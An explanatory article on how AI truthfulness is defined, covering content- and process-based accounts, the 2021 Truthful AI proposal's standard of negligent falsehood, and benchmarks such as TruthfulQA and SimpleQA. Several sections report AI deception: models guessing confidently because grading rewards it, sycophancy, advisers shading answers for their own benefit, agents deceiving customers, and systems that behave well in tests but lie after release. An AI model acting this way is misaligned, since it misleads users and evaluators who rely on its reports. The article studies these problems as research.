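# Defining the truthfulness of AI-generated outputs: process-based and content-based accounts

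## What it can mean to call an AI output truthful

People describe both AI outputs and the systems that produce them as truthful. Researchers test for truthfulness, developers try to train for it, and governments have begun to write it into policy, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. On a content account, an output is truthful if what it says matches the facts, however the system produced it. On a process account, an output is truthful if the system produced it in the right way, for instance by using a reliable method or by stating what it believes. The two accounts often agree, since good methods mostly lead to true statements. They disagree when a guess happens to be right or a careful method produces a false statement.

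### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

Most of the outputs in dispute come from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM produces text one word or word-piece at a time. It computes a probability for every piece that could come next, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process compares the text with the world. Some systems can also search the web or a database and add what they find to the text they continue.

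Developers build such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train it to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text. That text contains plenty of mistakes, which the model learns to reproduce. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that fits its training text well should still produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true.

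Their proof runs through a simpler task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can double as a sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and otherwise reject it. The model's rate of error when it generates statements then comes out at roughly twice the sorter's rate of error or more, leaving aside correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Spelling follows patterns, so a sorter can learn it. Birthdays follow none, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates to one right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. (A hallucination is a confident output that is false, or that its source does not support.)

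In the second stage, post-training, people rate the model's answers, and developers give it tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This reduces falsehoods, but an unfounded answer can also earn a high score. Exam-style grading commonly gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer, a refusal to answer, or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that under this scheme, a model that always guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise similar model that answers "I don't know" in those cases.

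Human ratings have a different weakness, since people reward what they believe to be true. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's opinion rather than the code's correctness. The difference shows only after training, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. They prove that feedback on a model's behaviour cannot rule this out with certainty if the evaluator would err on some cases outside the training.

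### Truth and truthfulness

Truth is a property of statements. The least controversial claim about it is a schema: "S" is true if and only if S. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie's birthday was 7 November" is true if and only if Marie Curie's birthday was 7 November. The logician Alfred Tarski treated a version of this schema as a test that any theory of truth must pass, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) notes that rival theories all accept it. Deflationists think there is nothing to add to the schema. Defenders of the correspondence theory add that a statement is true because it corresponds to a fact, some portion of reality that is as the statement describes it. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, 50.8 per cent accepted or leaned towards the correspondence theory, against 24.8 per cent for deflationism, according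 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*.

Anyone defining truthful AI can mostly ignore that dispute. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for governing what AI systems say, relies on the bare schema, which is enough for its purpose. The schema's narrow scope matters more. It leaves out who states S, why, and by what method, and it provides no way to find out whether S.

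In ordinary English, truthfulness is a trait of speakers, so a liar who says something true by accident is still not being truthful. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*, divided the trait into two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity. Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, explains Accuracy as the effort to work out what is true. Sincerity means telling others what one believes. (In AI research, "accuracy" usually means the share of a system's outputs that are true on a stated set of questions.) Both of Williams's virtues concern how a person arrives at a statement, so a witness can have both and still say something false.

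Writers on AI use "truthfulness" in several senses. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study of how LLMs represent true statements internally, uses it for a property of a statement: its match with world knowledge, or with a given context such as the invented scenario in a mathematics problem. Evans and colleagues apply the word to systems. In their strictest sense, a system is truthful if everything it states is true, and in their everyday sense, if it rarely states falsehoods. A system that never states anything meets the strict definition, so they add that developers should also aim for useful answers. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines truthfulness as the ability to represent facts accurately, and groups three problems under it: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they already believe) and lapses of honesty. The definition concerns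 content, but a sycophantic answer can be true if the user happens to be right, in which case the problem is how the answer was produced.

### Content and process accounts

The content-based account is easier to state than the process-based one. According to Friedl and colleagues, when a question asks for the value of a variable Y, such as a date of birth, the answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y. This definition does not refer to the system that gave the answer.

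Process accounts come in at least three versions. One calls an output truthful if it came from a highly reliable method, meaning one that tends to yield true outputs over a stated range of uses. This idea descends from reliabilism, a theory of justified belief and knowledge. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." It might come from a calibrated instrument, whose logs and reference standards would expose an error. It might also come from an LLM that has no access to the sample and produces the number only because such numbers are usual in such reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but a mistake would have a chance of coming to light only in the first. Reynolds calls the sentence strongly answerable when it comes from the instrument and weakly answerable when it comes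 from the LLM. Reynolds does not offer this distinction as a definition of truthfulness, but a method-based definition needs one of this kind.

In another version, an output is truthful if it states what the system believes, whether or not the belief is true. AI researchers usually call this honesty and reserve "truthful" for the content-based sense. Friedl and colleagues define the honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, given what it has observed. They find this standard practical because any system can report its best guess, while never being wrong may be too much to ask, since no system knows everything. The definition assumes that the system has beliefs, and whether LLMs do is disputed.

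The most lenient version requires only the absence of deliberate distortion. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, come close to it. They imagine a model that was trained only on flat-earth literature and describes the shape of the Earth as "a pancake". They call this incompetence, not falsehood, because a falsehood requires that the model had access to the truth and produced something else. Access is a weaker condition than intent, and they set aside the possibility that AI systems have intentions of their own. Evans and colleagues come closer to a standard of deliberate distortion without assuming that the speaker has a mind. They count a false statement as a lie if it results from strong selection for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth.

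These versions can conflict. For example, a chatbot might find a date on a carelessly written fan page, take it to be correct and repeat it. It would be stating what it believes and distorting nothing, but its method would be poor.

### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the date of birth of a little-known local politician. The chatbot either looks the date up in a usually reliable source or guesses. If it guesses, it finds no date much more likely than any other, but states one without mentioning its uncertainty because confident answers score better.

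| | The date is right | The date is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot looked it up** | (a) Truthful on both kinds of account | (c) Truthful on process accounts only |
| **The chatbot guessed** | (b) Truthful on the content account only | (d) Truthful on neither |

Nobody has to choose a definition for (a) or (d), and (d) is fairly common. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

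If they had asked about enough people, about one guess in 365 would have been right. A correct guess of this kind is (b). On the content account, a lucky date is as truthful as one from a register, and a test that compares dates with an answer key cannot distinguish them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess may earn a mark but a blank never does. The lucky date fails on the process accounts because the method would nearly always have produced a falsehood, the chatbot did not believe the date was right, and the flat wording presented a guess as knowledge. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls speech without concern for its truth "bullshit", and such speech can still be true.

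In (c) the chatbot consulted, say, an official register in which a clerk had mistyped the year. The answer is false, so it is untruthful on the content account. It is truthful on the process accounts, because the source is normally good, the chatbot believed what it found there, and it reported the date without alteration. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) use the familiar term "honest mistake" for this. Even Evans and colleagues, who defend a content account, think it unfair to penalise a system for a false statement when all the information pointed to its being true, which is a consideration about process.

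The agreement over (d) is weaker than it looks in the grid, because it depends on how the system guessed. Taken literally, the definition in Friedl and colleagues makes a system that finds all 365 dates equally probable honest whichever one it names, since no other date is more probable. A system that picks a date at random, with nothing pushing it towards false confidence, has not distorted anything either. Only the reliable-method version rules out the wrong guess without further assumptions.

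### Difficulties on each side

Applying a content account requires someone to decide what the facts are. Corrêa and Mönig describe "ground truth", the standard against which to check an output, as information from direct observation and measurement or, in fields such as the humanities, as what the majority agrees on. Their example of majority agreement is that slavery is morally abhorrent. This example shows a problem with their standard, since in a slaveholding society the majority could have agreed on the opposite. Evans and colleagues concede that nobody fully knows what is true and that any mechanism for determining it will make errors.

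Some statements cannot be checked against an available fact. A chatbot's prediction about next year's election may turn out true, but a person has to decide whether to rely on it before the result is known. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain is even harder to assess, because neither a wet day nor a dry one shows it to be false. It is controversial whether moral facts exist at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the positions open to a correspondence theorist: moral claims are neither true nor false, or they are all false, or they correspond to facts of another kind, such as facts about social behaviour, or there are moral facts. Anyone who scores a chatbot's answers about euthanasia as true or false takes a side in this dispute.

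True statements can also mislead. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow a case in which John asks his new girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading people in this way, but they leave this requirement out of their main definition because they consider a definition that includes it too vague to enforce.

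A process account avoids some of this trouble because it can assess a prediction on the day the system makes it, but we must decide which process counts. Reynolds assesses the whole arrangement of model, records, tools and reviewers in use for a task, and the same model can do well in one arrangement and badly in another. Even within a single arrangement, whether the method is reliable can depend on how we describe it. In (c), it is reliable if described as "consulting official registers" but not if described as "consulting this entry in this register".

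The process is also hard to observe. A user who receives a date of birth sees only the date, which can read the same whether it came from a lookup or a confident guess. Developers can record a system's searches, but they too may be unable to determine its beliefs, if it has any. Corrêa and Mönig's condition is no easier to check without knowing what was in the training data.

One question is why process should matter once a statement is true. Philosophers call a version of this the swamping problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates with coffee: a good cup is no better for having come from a reliable machine. By the same reasoning, a correct date of birth is no more valuable if it comes from a register than if it is a guess. Process does matter to a user who does not yet know that the date is correct, because the method is the best evidence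 about this answer and the next one. But a defender of the content account can accept this and still treat process only as evidence of truthfulness, not as part of its definition. Putting process into the definition requires holding that it matters for its own sake. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues offer one reason to hold this in the case of honesty, which they tie to giving another person grounds for trust. They add that honesty in this sense applies only to systems that it is apt to treat as persons.

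## The 2021 Truthful AI proposal and its standard of negligent falsehood

Evans and seven colleagues, most of them at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published the fullest content-based definition in 2021. Their main example of a language model was GPT-3, which was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. They worried more about its successors. An AI system that sells things will tend to make whichever statements lead to sales, and it can hold millions of conversations at once. It can lie to the customers who know least about the product while telling the truth to anyone who might notice a lie. Some people will be misled by such a system, and others will stop believing it and miss the true things it could have told them. Evans and colleagues wanted standards high enough that people could rely on AI statements without checking each one.

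### Truthful, honest and undeluded

The proposal separates three properties, each of which has a strict form:

- Truthful: for every S, states(S) → true(S). Everything the system states is true.
- Honest: for every S, states(S) → believes(S). The system believes everything it states.
- Undeluded: for every S, believes(S) → true(S). Everything the system believes is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. But a truthful system need not be honest, because it could state only true things while believing none of them if its guesses always happened to be right. Evans and colleagues call a fully truthful system "almost guaranteed" to be honest, which is plausible in practice, since a system's guesses would not all be right over thousands of questions. Like Friedl and colleagues, they think complete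 honesty is easier to achieve than complete truthfulness.

The first formula captures what "Truthful AI" calls narrow truthfulness. A broadly truthful system would also avoid misleading people with true statements, speak clearly and admit the limits of its knowledge. The paper bases its rules on the narrow sense, which ignores why a system made a statement and how a particular listener understood it, so Mary's reply to John about Valentino's illness would meet this standard.

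"Truthful AI" suggests that "truthfulness amplification", asking a truthful system follow-up questions about its earlier statements, could recover some of what the narrow sense of truthfulness leaves out. A user might ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether a trusted auditor would call the conversation misleading. If John asked Mary whether he would feel misled once he knew everything about her week, a narrowly truthful Mary would have to say yes or refuse to answer, and refusing would itself be suspicious.

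This only works for users who think to ask. A system that knew its users well could learn which ones never ask and mislead only them. Some of the most useful questions are about the system itself, such as whether it chose a statement in order to persuade. *Truthful AI* accepts that evaluators without tools for inspecting a system's internal workings would have only indirect evidence about whether its answers to such questions were true.

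### The case against relying on honesty

Evans and colleagues argue against a standard that only requires AI systems to say what they believe, first because nobody can identify the beliefs of an arbitrary AI system, if it has any. A developer who wanted a system to lie could make it so opaque that no one could show a mismatch between its statements and its beliefs.

Later work supports this for AI systems in general. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, says that researchers can sometimes determine what a model takes to be true by examining its internal workings, and that honesty is "operationally undefined" where they cannot. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is more cautious and says that even in the successful cases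 these techniques can "suggest" what a system believes. Researchers have also built tests that infer beliefs from behaviour, such as MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its statements otherwise.

The difficulty with honesty, however, is in checking it, and truthfulness is similarly hard to check because evaluators do not have direct access to the facts either. Evans and colleagues would include honesty tests when certifying a system, and object only to relying on them alone.

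Evans and colleagues also point out that a future AI system might have many parts that interact in complex ways. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that other staff know to be false, and we might say that the company lied although the spokesperson did not. Similarly, in a sufficiently complex AI system, there may be no identifiable part that said something it did not believe. A truthfulness standard could still hold the company that built the system responsible, provided the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood. This is a good reason to judge the whole system, but if the correct fact was in a database that the answering part could not search, someone must still decide whether the system "had" that fact. Evans and colleagues suggest that developers should be responsible for information they should reasonably have given their systems, which settles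 some of these cases.

*Truthful AI* also argues that an honesty rule rewards what it calls strategic delusion. Suppose a developer's training process rewards a model for honesty and also for telling customers that a supplement cures colds. The model can earn both rewards only if it comes to believe that the supplement works. A developer could also plant the false belief deliberately, or build a system whose beliefs change for the length of a conversation.

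Nejati-Mehr and colleagues agree that honesty in this sense would push systems towards such strategies, though they doubt whether an AI system can alter its own beliefs directly. They attribute the problem to the definition. In one of their examples, a detective called Cooper wants secrets from a flat-earth society that tests new members with a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe during the meeting that the Earth is flat, passes the test and learns the secrets. When he tells the members that the Earth is flat, he is saying what he believes, but his statement is part of a dishonest plan. An agent trained to be honest in everything it did would not have taken the pill.

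This works for Cooper because he made his plan beforehand. A model that picked up a false belief in training because the belief was rewarded may never have planned anything. For that case, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues can appeal to another part of their account, on which honest speakers do not say things without adequate evidence. A negligent falsehood would then be dishonest too. Evans and colleagues make the same demand about evidence, but as part of truthfulness rather than honesty. On both accounts, somebody has to judge whether the evidence was good enough. The two groups still disagree about whether a true but misleading answer like Mary's breaks the rule.

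### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

No one could apply a strict ban on stating falsehoods, because people often do not know what is false. Evans and colleagues therefore apply the ban to suspected falsehoods instead, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable risk depends on the context and on how confidently the statement is worded. A claim with a 60 per cent chance of being true might be acceptable with the word "probably" but not as a flat assertion. This standard departs from the strict ban, since a suspected falsehood can turn out to be true.

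The 2021 Truthful AI proposal would also excuse honest mistakes and errors on questions that were beyond any AI system of the day. It would penalise only negligent falsehoods, which are suspected falsehoods that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as false. Evaluators would consider what information the system had or could easily have obtained, and how well contemporary AI understands the topic.

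Under the proposal, evaluators would not consider why the system made the statement, so a system built to deceive and one that was careless would break the rule equally. They would also ignore how capable the particular system was, because developers could otherwise escape penalties by releasing weak ones. Instead, they would compare the system with what AI systems in general can do, much as courts in negligence cases compare a defendant with a reasonable person.

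One way to make this comparison is to put other AI systems in the same position. Suppose a system selling hats says that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB band. The claim is negligent if nearly every other sales system would have described the hats more accurately or said that it did not know. The method fails where one system dominates a market, or where every system in it has the same reason to exaggerate.

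The alternative is to give each statement two scores for accuracy, from 0 to 1. Human or AI evaluators give one, using everything known by the time they judge. A group of benchmark AI systems with limited resources gives the other. The statement is a negligent falsehood only if both scores fall below a set threshold. The chatbot that states a local politician's date of birth shows how this would work, with illustrative scores and a threshold of 0.5.

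| What the chatbot did | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the right date from an official register | Near 1 | High | Acceptable |
| Copied a date that a clerk had mistyped in the register | Near 0 | High | Acceptable |
| Guessed wrongly | Near 0 | Near 0 | Negligent |
| Guessed rightly, and the evaluators have the birth certificate | Near 1 | Near 0 | Acceptable |
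| Guessed rightly, but nobody can find a record of the date | Near 0 | Near 0 | Negligent |

The chatbot breaks no rule by stating the mistyped date, because good evidence excuses a false statement here, as it would on a process account. But the evaluators don't examine how the chatbot arrived at its statement. It guesses in the same way in the last two rows, and the verdict depends on whether the evaluators can find the birth certificate. (Evans and colleagues would let them cancel a penalty if the statement later proved true.) A guess that happened to match the clerk's typing error would also pass, because the register supports it. By contrast, a chatbot that repeated a wrong date from a carelessly written fan page could be negligent even if it believed the page, since it had no good reason to rely on the page.

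The benchmark systems would improve over the years, so a sentence that was excusable in 2021 might be negligent now. "Truthful AI" deliberately proposes standards that start out lenient, so that the cost of meeting them doesn't drive useful systems off the market, and rise as truthfulness becomes cheaper to achieve.

### Lies and the selection of statements

Although their proposal is content-based, Evans and colleagues define an AI lie by the process that produced the statement, which is strong selection for the speaker's benefit. They do not define a negligent falsehood this way.

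A footnote makes it more precise in terms of what the system would have said under different circumstances. In the hat seller example, suppose the system would have made the same claim whether the hats blocked all ultraviolet light or none, but would have dropped it if customers had preferred hats that let the light through. Its statement then depends on the seller's benefit rather than the facts, and if it is also false, it is a lie.

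An experiment on AI advisers shows a gap in this definition. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) used an economic model in which an adviser knows the true value of a quantity but would benefit if the person advised acted on a value that differs from it by a fixed bias, b. The study put eight language models in the adviser's position and recorded 39,569 calls to them. By default, the models reported the true value plus b. Whenever b is not zero, these reports are false by exactly the amount that serves the adviser. But they rise and fall one-for-one with the true value, so they correlate with it perfectly. The footnote requires a lie to correlate very little with the facts, so these reports are not lies under it. Taken at face value, they would still be negligent falsehoods, because the models had the true value.

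It can also be hard to tell what selected for a falsehood. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measured how often AI agents deceived people in situations such as a customer's claim for a refund. One model's deception rate was 21 per cent at first, 23 to 25 per cent after training that favoured the business, and 17 to 18 per cent after training that favoured honesty. Most of the deception therefore predated any pressure the researchers added. To call it lying in Evans and colleagues' sense, someone would have to find its source in the model's earlier training or its instructions. A rule against negligent falsehoods appeals to them in large part because it avoids this inquiry.

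### How the evaluating bodies would work

Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution. Certifiers would test whole systems before release, and adjudicators would judge statements that users challenged afterwards. Either could be a public agency, an industry body or something decentralised like Wikipedia, and standards might be voluntary or compulsory.

An adjudicator would first have to settle what the system had claimed. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means highest, but false if it means largest by volume. The adjudicator would score both readings and weight each by how likely listeners were to understand the sentence that way. To keep costs down, software could handle most complaints by predicting what a full investigation would find. Full investigations would be rare enough that expert panels or juries could decide them and publish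 their reasons.

Even a full investigation would not settle some questions. Economists disagree about how minimum wages affect employment, for example, and none of them need be making an obvious mistake. The proposal would treat an unqualified answer to such a question as negligent but allow almost any answer with enough caveats. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. But caveats can also mislead users. If a system known for its expertise says it has no idea whether a treatment works when the evidence is in fact good, many users will wrongly take that as a sign that the evidence is poor.

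If a system states one negligent falsehood per thousand inputs, certifiers need several thousand test inputs to estimate the rate. They must also decide how much worse a clear falsehood is than a half-truth. Evans and colleagues suggest counting each claim as (1 − accuracy)<sup>a</sup>, where a higher a gives more weight to severe falsehoods. A claim with an accuracy of 0 counts as much as two claims with an accuracy of 0.5 when a = 1, and as much as eight when a = 3.

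A system can do well on average and still tell a damaging lie. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. It is perfectly calibrated, because 90 per cent of the statements are true, but it has badly misled anyone who cared about the false one. Certifiers would therefore also search for the inputs on which a system behaves worst. *Truthful AI* doubts that any system could avoid every negligent falsehood under such a search, but suggests that certifiers might reasonably demand that it never lie to cover up an earlier mistake.

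A developer might also build a system that behaves well in tests and lies after release, much as Volkswagen built cars that limited their emissions during tests but not on the road. Partly for this reason, *Truthful AI* suggests that certifiers could examine whether a system's training rewarded lying. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a check of roughly this kind, which predicts before training whether a given reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support. The check has been tried only on small models, using a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, so it is not yet a test for the systems that certifiers would care about most.

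### Certifying credibility instead of truth

Evaluators can only compare a statement with their own best judgement of the facts. Critics of the proposal conclude that evaluators could therefore never certify a system as truthful, only as credible, meaning that it rarely says anything they recognise as badly wrong. Developers could pass most easily by training the system to satisfy the evaluators, but it would then depart from the truth wherever the evaluators were mistaken or easy to fool. Sycophancy is already an example, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* traces it to training chatbots for users' approval.

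On this view, certification might do harm. A system with an incentive to mislead would have to give up outright falsehoods but could still use selective truths, emotional appeals and persuasive stories, and its certificate would encourage people to be less wary of it. In a related argument about regulating AI hallucinations, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) claims that stricter accuracy requirements may lead users to trust misinformation more, because "accuracy" often means only agreement with a reference dataset.

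Evans and colleagues anticipated parts of this. They concede that the few falsehoods that slip through could do more damage when people trust the system, but they expect total harm to fall, and they recommend extra checks when the stakes are high. Against subtler manipulation they mainly offer truthfulness amplification, which has the weaknesses already described. Nobody has shown that manipulation would shift from falsehoods to other means on a large scale, and any such shift would probably depend on the system's incentives. For example, a chatbot that earns a commission has more incentive to manipulate users without stating falsehoods than one that answers questions about train times.

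The gap between credibility and truth is small for dates of birth, which evaluators can usually check against a record, but larger for new scientific questions. Evans and colleagues mention a public health agency that wanted its AI system to say, in mid-2020, that COVID-19 was airborne. Evaluators who followed the official advice of the time might have marked this true statement down.

The gap also grows when AI systems know more than their evaluators, who must then either penalise claims they cannot check or let the system lie freely. In 2021, *Truthful AI* stated that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, leading models have since surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. As remedies, *Truthful AI* suggested letting trusted AI systems assist the human evaluators and examining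 a system's internal workings directly. If evaluators certified systems by how the systems reason or were trained, the content-based standard would rest on evidence about process.

### Political capture

A body that decides which statements AI systems may make would attract people who want to control it. Evans and colleagues themselves bring up the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They describe how a government might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would become precedents and perhaps training data for the AI systems that judged later cases. The judges' bias could then outlast the government. They also worry that controls on AI speech might spread to human speech, for example if people came to expect everyone's AI assistant to vouch for what its owner said.

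The main safeguard in *Truthful AI* is the freedom to dissent with caveats. A system could say that the official evaluators would probably reject its next statement, and then make it. A ban on expressing some opinion even with caveats would be a warning sign. *Truthful AI* also proposes that evaluators rely on evidence instead of precedent, and that their work be divided among several bodies or given to a decentralised one. It acknowledges that having more bodies raises the chance that someone captures at least one of them.

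It is doubtful that decentralisation would help. Prediction markets and open-source software projects have a good record partly because people soon find out who was right, for example when a candidate wins an election or a program crashes. No such event settles what causes inequality between two social groups. Evans and colleagues can answer that most of the benefits do not depend on such questions, since an AI system can help look for a cancer treatment without taking a position on religion. But a false ruling may affect answers on other topics. If evaluators insist on a popular falsehood and also require consistency, a system must change its answers to related questions to fit.

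### The proposal since 2021

Some of the proposal's ideas have lasted better than its standard. Evans also helped write TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark of common misconceptions. In discussing truthfulness, both editions of the *Singapore Consensus* cite the proposal's suggestion that developers train models on suitable data, rather than its standard of negligent falsehood. They define dishonesty as a mismatch between what a system asserts and what it believes.

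Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "truthful" in this belief-based way. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which treats being truthful as one component of honesty. It means that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true", which Evans and colleagues call being honest. Under the constitution, Claude should also keep tracking the truth and refuse to deceive itself. This guards against delusion, but it relies on the model's own efforts and not on an outside evaluator.

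## Benchmarks that score answers against a key

The designers of a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, write the answer key in advance, whereas the certifiers and adjudicators in the 2021 proposal would have decided case by case which statements were false. Researchers put the questions to a system, compare its replies with the key and report a score. Content accounts usually take this form in practice, which requires decisions that the definition leaves open, such as how to score "I don't know" and who writes the key.

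### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Some people would answer each question wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied that it can help.

Lin and colleagues studied what they call imitative falsehoods, which a model produces because they are common in its training text. A larger model predicts that text better, so it should repeat more of them. The results roughly fit this prediction. The largest model in one family was 17 per cent less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

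Lin and colleagues counted a claim as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though it is true according to astrology. An answer is truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a falsehood. "No comment" is therefore truthful, even when the model has in some sense learned the answer, and a model that always gave this answer would score 100 per cent. For this reason, they scored separately whether each answer was informative.

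With a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, GPT-3 gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions, the best result of any model tested, but only 21 per cent of its answers were both true and informative. The human figures, 94 and 87 per cent, came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each.

Lin and colleagues wrote the key themselves and also graded the answers. When they showed an outside researcher one true and one false reference answer to each of 100 questions, the researcher disagreed with them on 7 per cent. Lin and colleagues also marked 6 per cent of the human participant's answers as false. They suspect that both outsiders made some mistakes because they were short of time, and they point out that the gaps between models were mostly larger than these percentages. That was a fair reply in 2021, when the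 best model scored 58 per cent, but it would not apply to two models that score 93 and 95 per cent, because the gap between them is smaller than either rate of disagreement.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calls TruthfulQA saturated, meaning that modern models do too well on it for the scores to tell them apart. GPT-3's score of 58 per cent is also not an estimate of how often it told the truth in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues were looking for a weakness. They discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, then used what they had learned to write 380 more.

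### Short questions with one answer

Newer tests mostly ask for obscure facts. The best known is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change, and two people had to reach that answer independently. At least one of four answers to each question from OpenAI's models also had to be wrong.

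A language model compares each reply with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a system attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, the F-score is 2*c*/(*n* + *a*). A wrong answer gives a lower F-score than an abstention because it increases *a* without increasing *c*.

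However, a wrong answer lowers the F-score only slightly more than an abstention does. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above *c*/(*n* + *a*), which is half the current score. A system with an F-score of 40 per cent therefore gains by guessing when it is 21 per cent sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative. But the F-score is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model, includes it and describes abstention under it as "neither free nor fatal".

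The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions with a cleaner key and tested 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question and got 55 per cent right and 44 per cent wrong. Claude Opus 4 attempted about a third and got 19 per cent of all questions right and 16 per cent wrong. Gemini's F-score was almost twice as high, at 55.6 against 28.3. Under TruthfulQA's definition, an answer is truthful as long as it doesn't assert a falsehood, so Claude would have scored higher, at 84 per cent against 56.

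These models had to answer from memory. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results when models can use tools such as web search, so the scores are little guide to how accurate a chatbot is when it looks things up.

The firm Artificial Analysis built a harder test of memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions don't affect it. At the launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version with 67, according to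 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent. Subtracting the net score from this shows that it answered about 12 per cent of questions wrongly, and the remaining 9 per cent were not fully answered. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this proportion the hallucination rate. The lowest is 4 per cent, for two Gemini 4 models, and the next lowest is 8 per cent, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model with low accuracy can still have a low hallucination rate if it abstains on most of the questions it can't answer correctly.

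### Making a wrong answer cost something

Kalai and colleagues' proof that training on true text still leads to falsehoods relies on facts that appear only once in that text. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. The share of birthdays that appear once in the training text therefore indicates how many others the model has never seen. The model can't infer those birthdays because they follow no pattern.

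The proof applies to models fresh from pretraining, whose probabilities match those of the text. Hallucination is avoidable after that. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They explain why finished models still guess by looking at how benchmarks grade answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer containing a hallucination.

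They propose adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the system's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose that *t* is 0.75, so a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the system is 60 per cent sure. Answering then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the system does better to abstain. At 80 per cent sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and it should answer.

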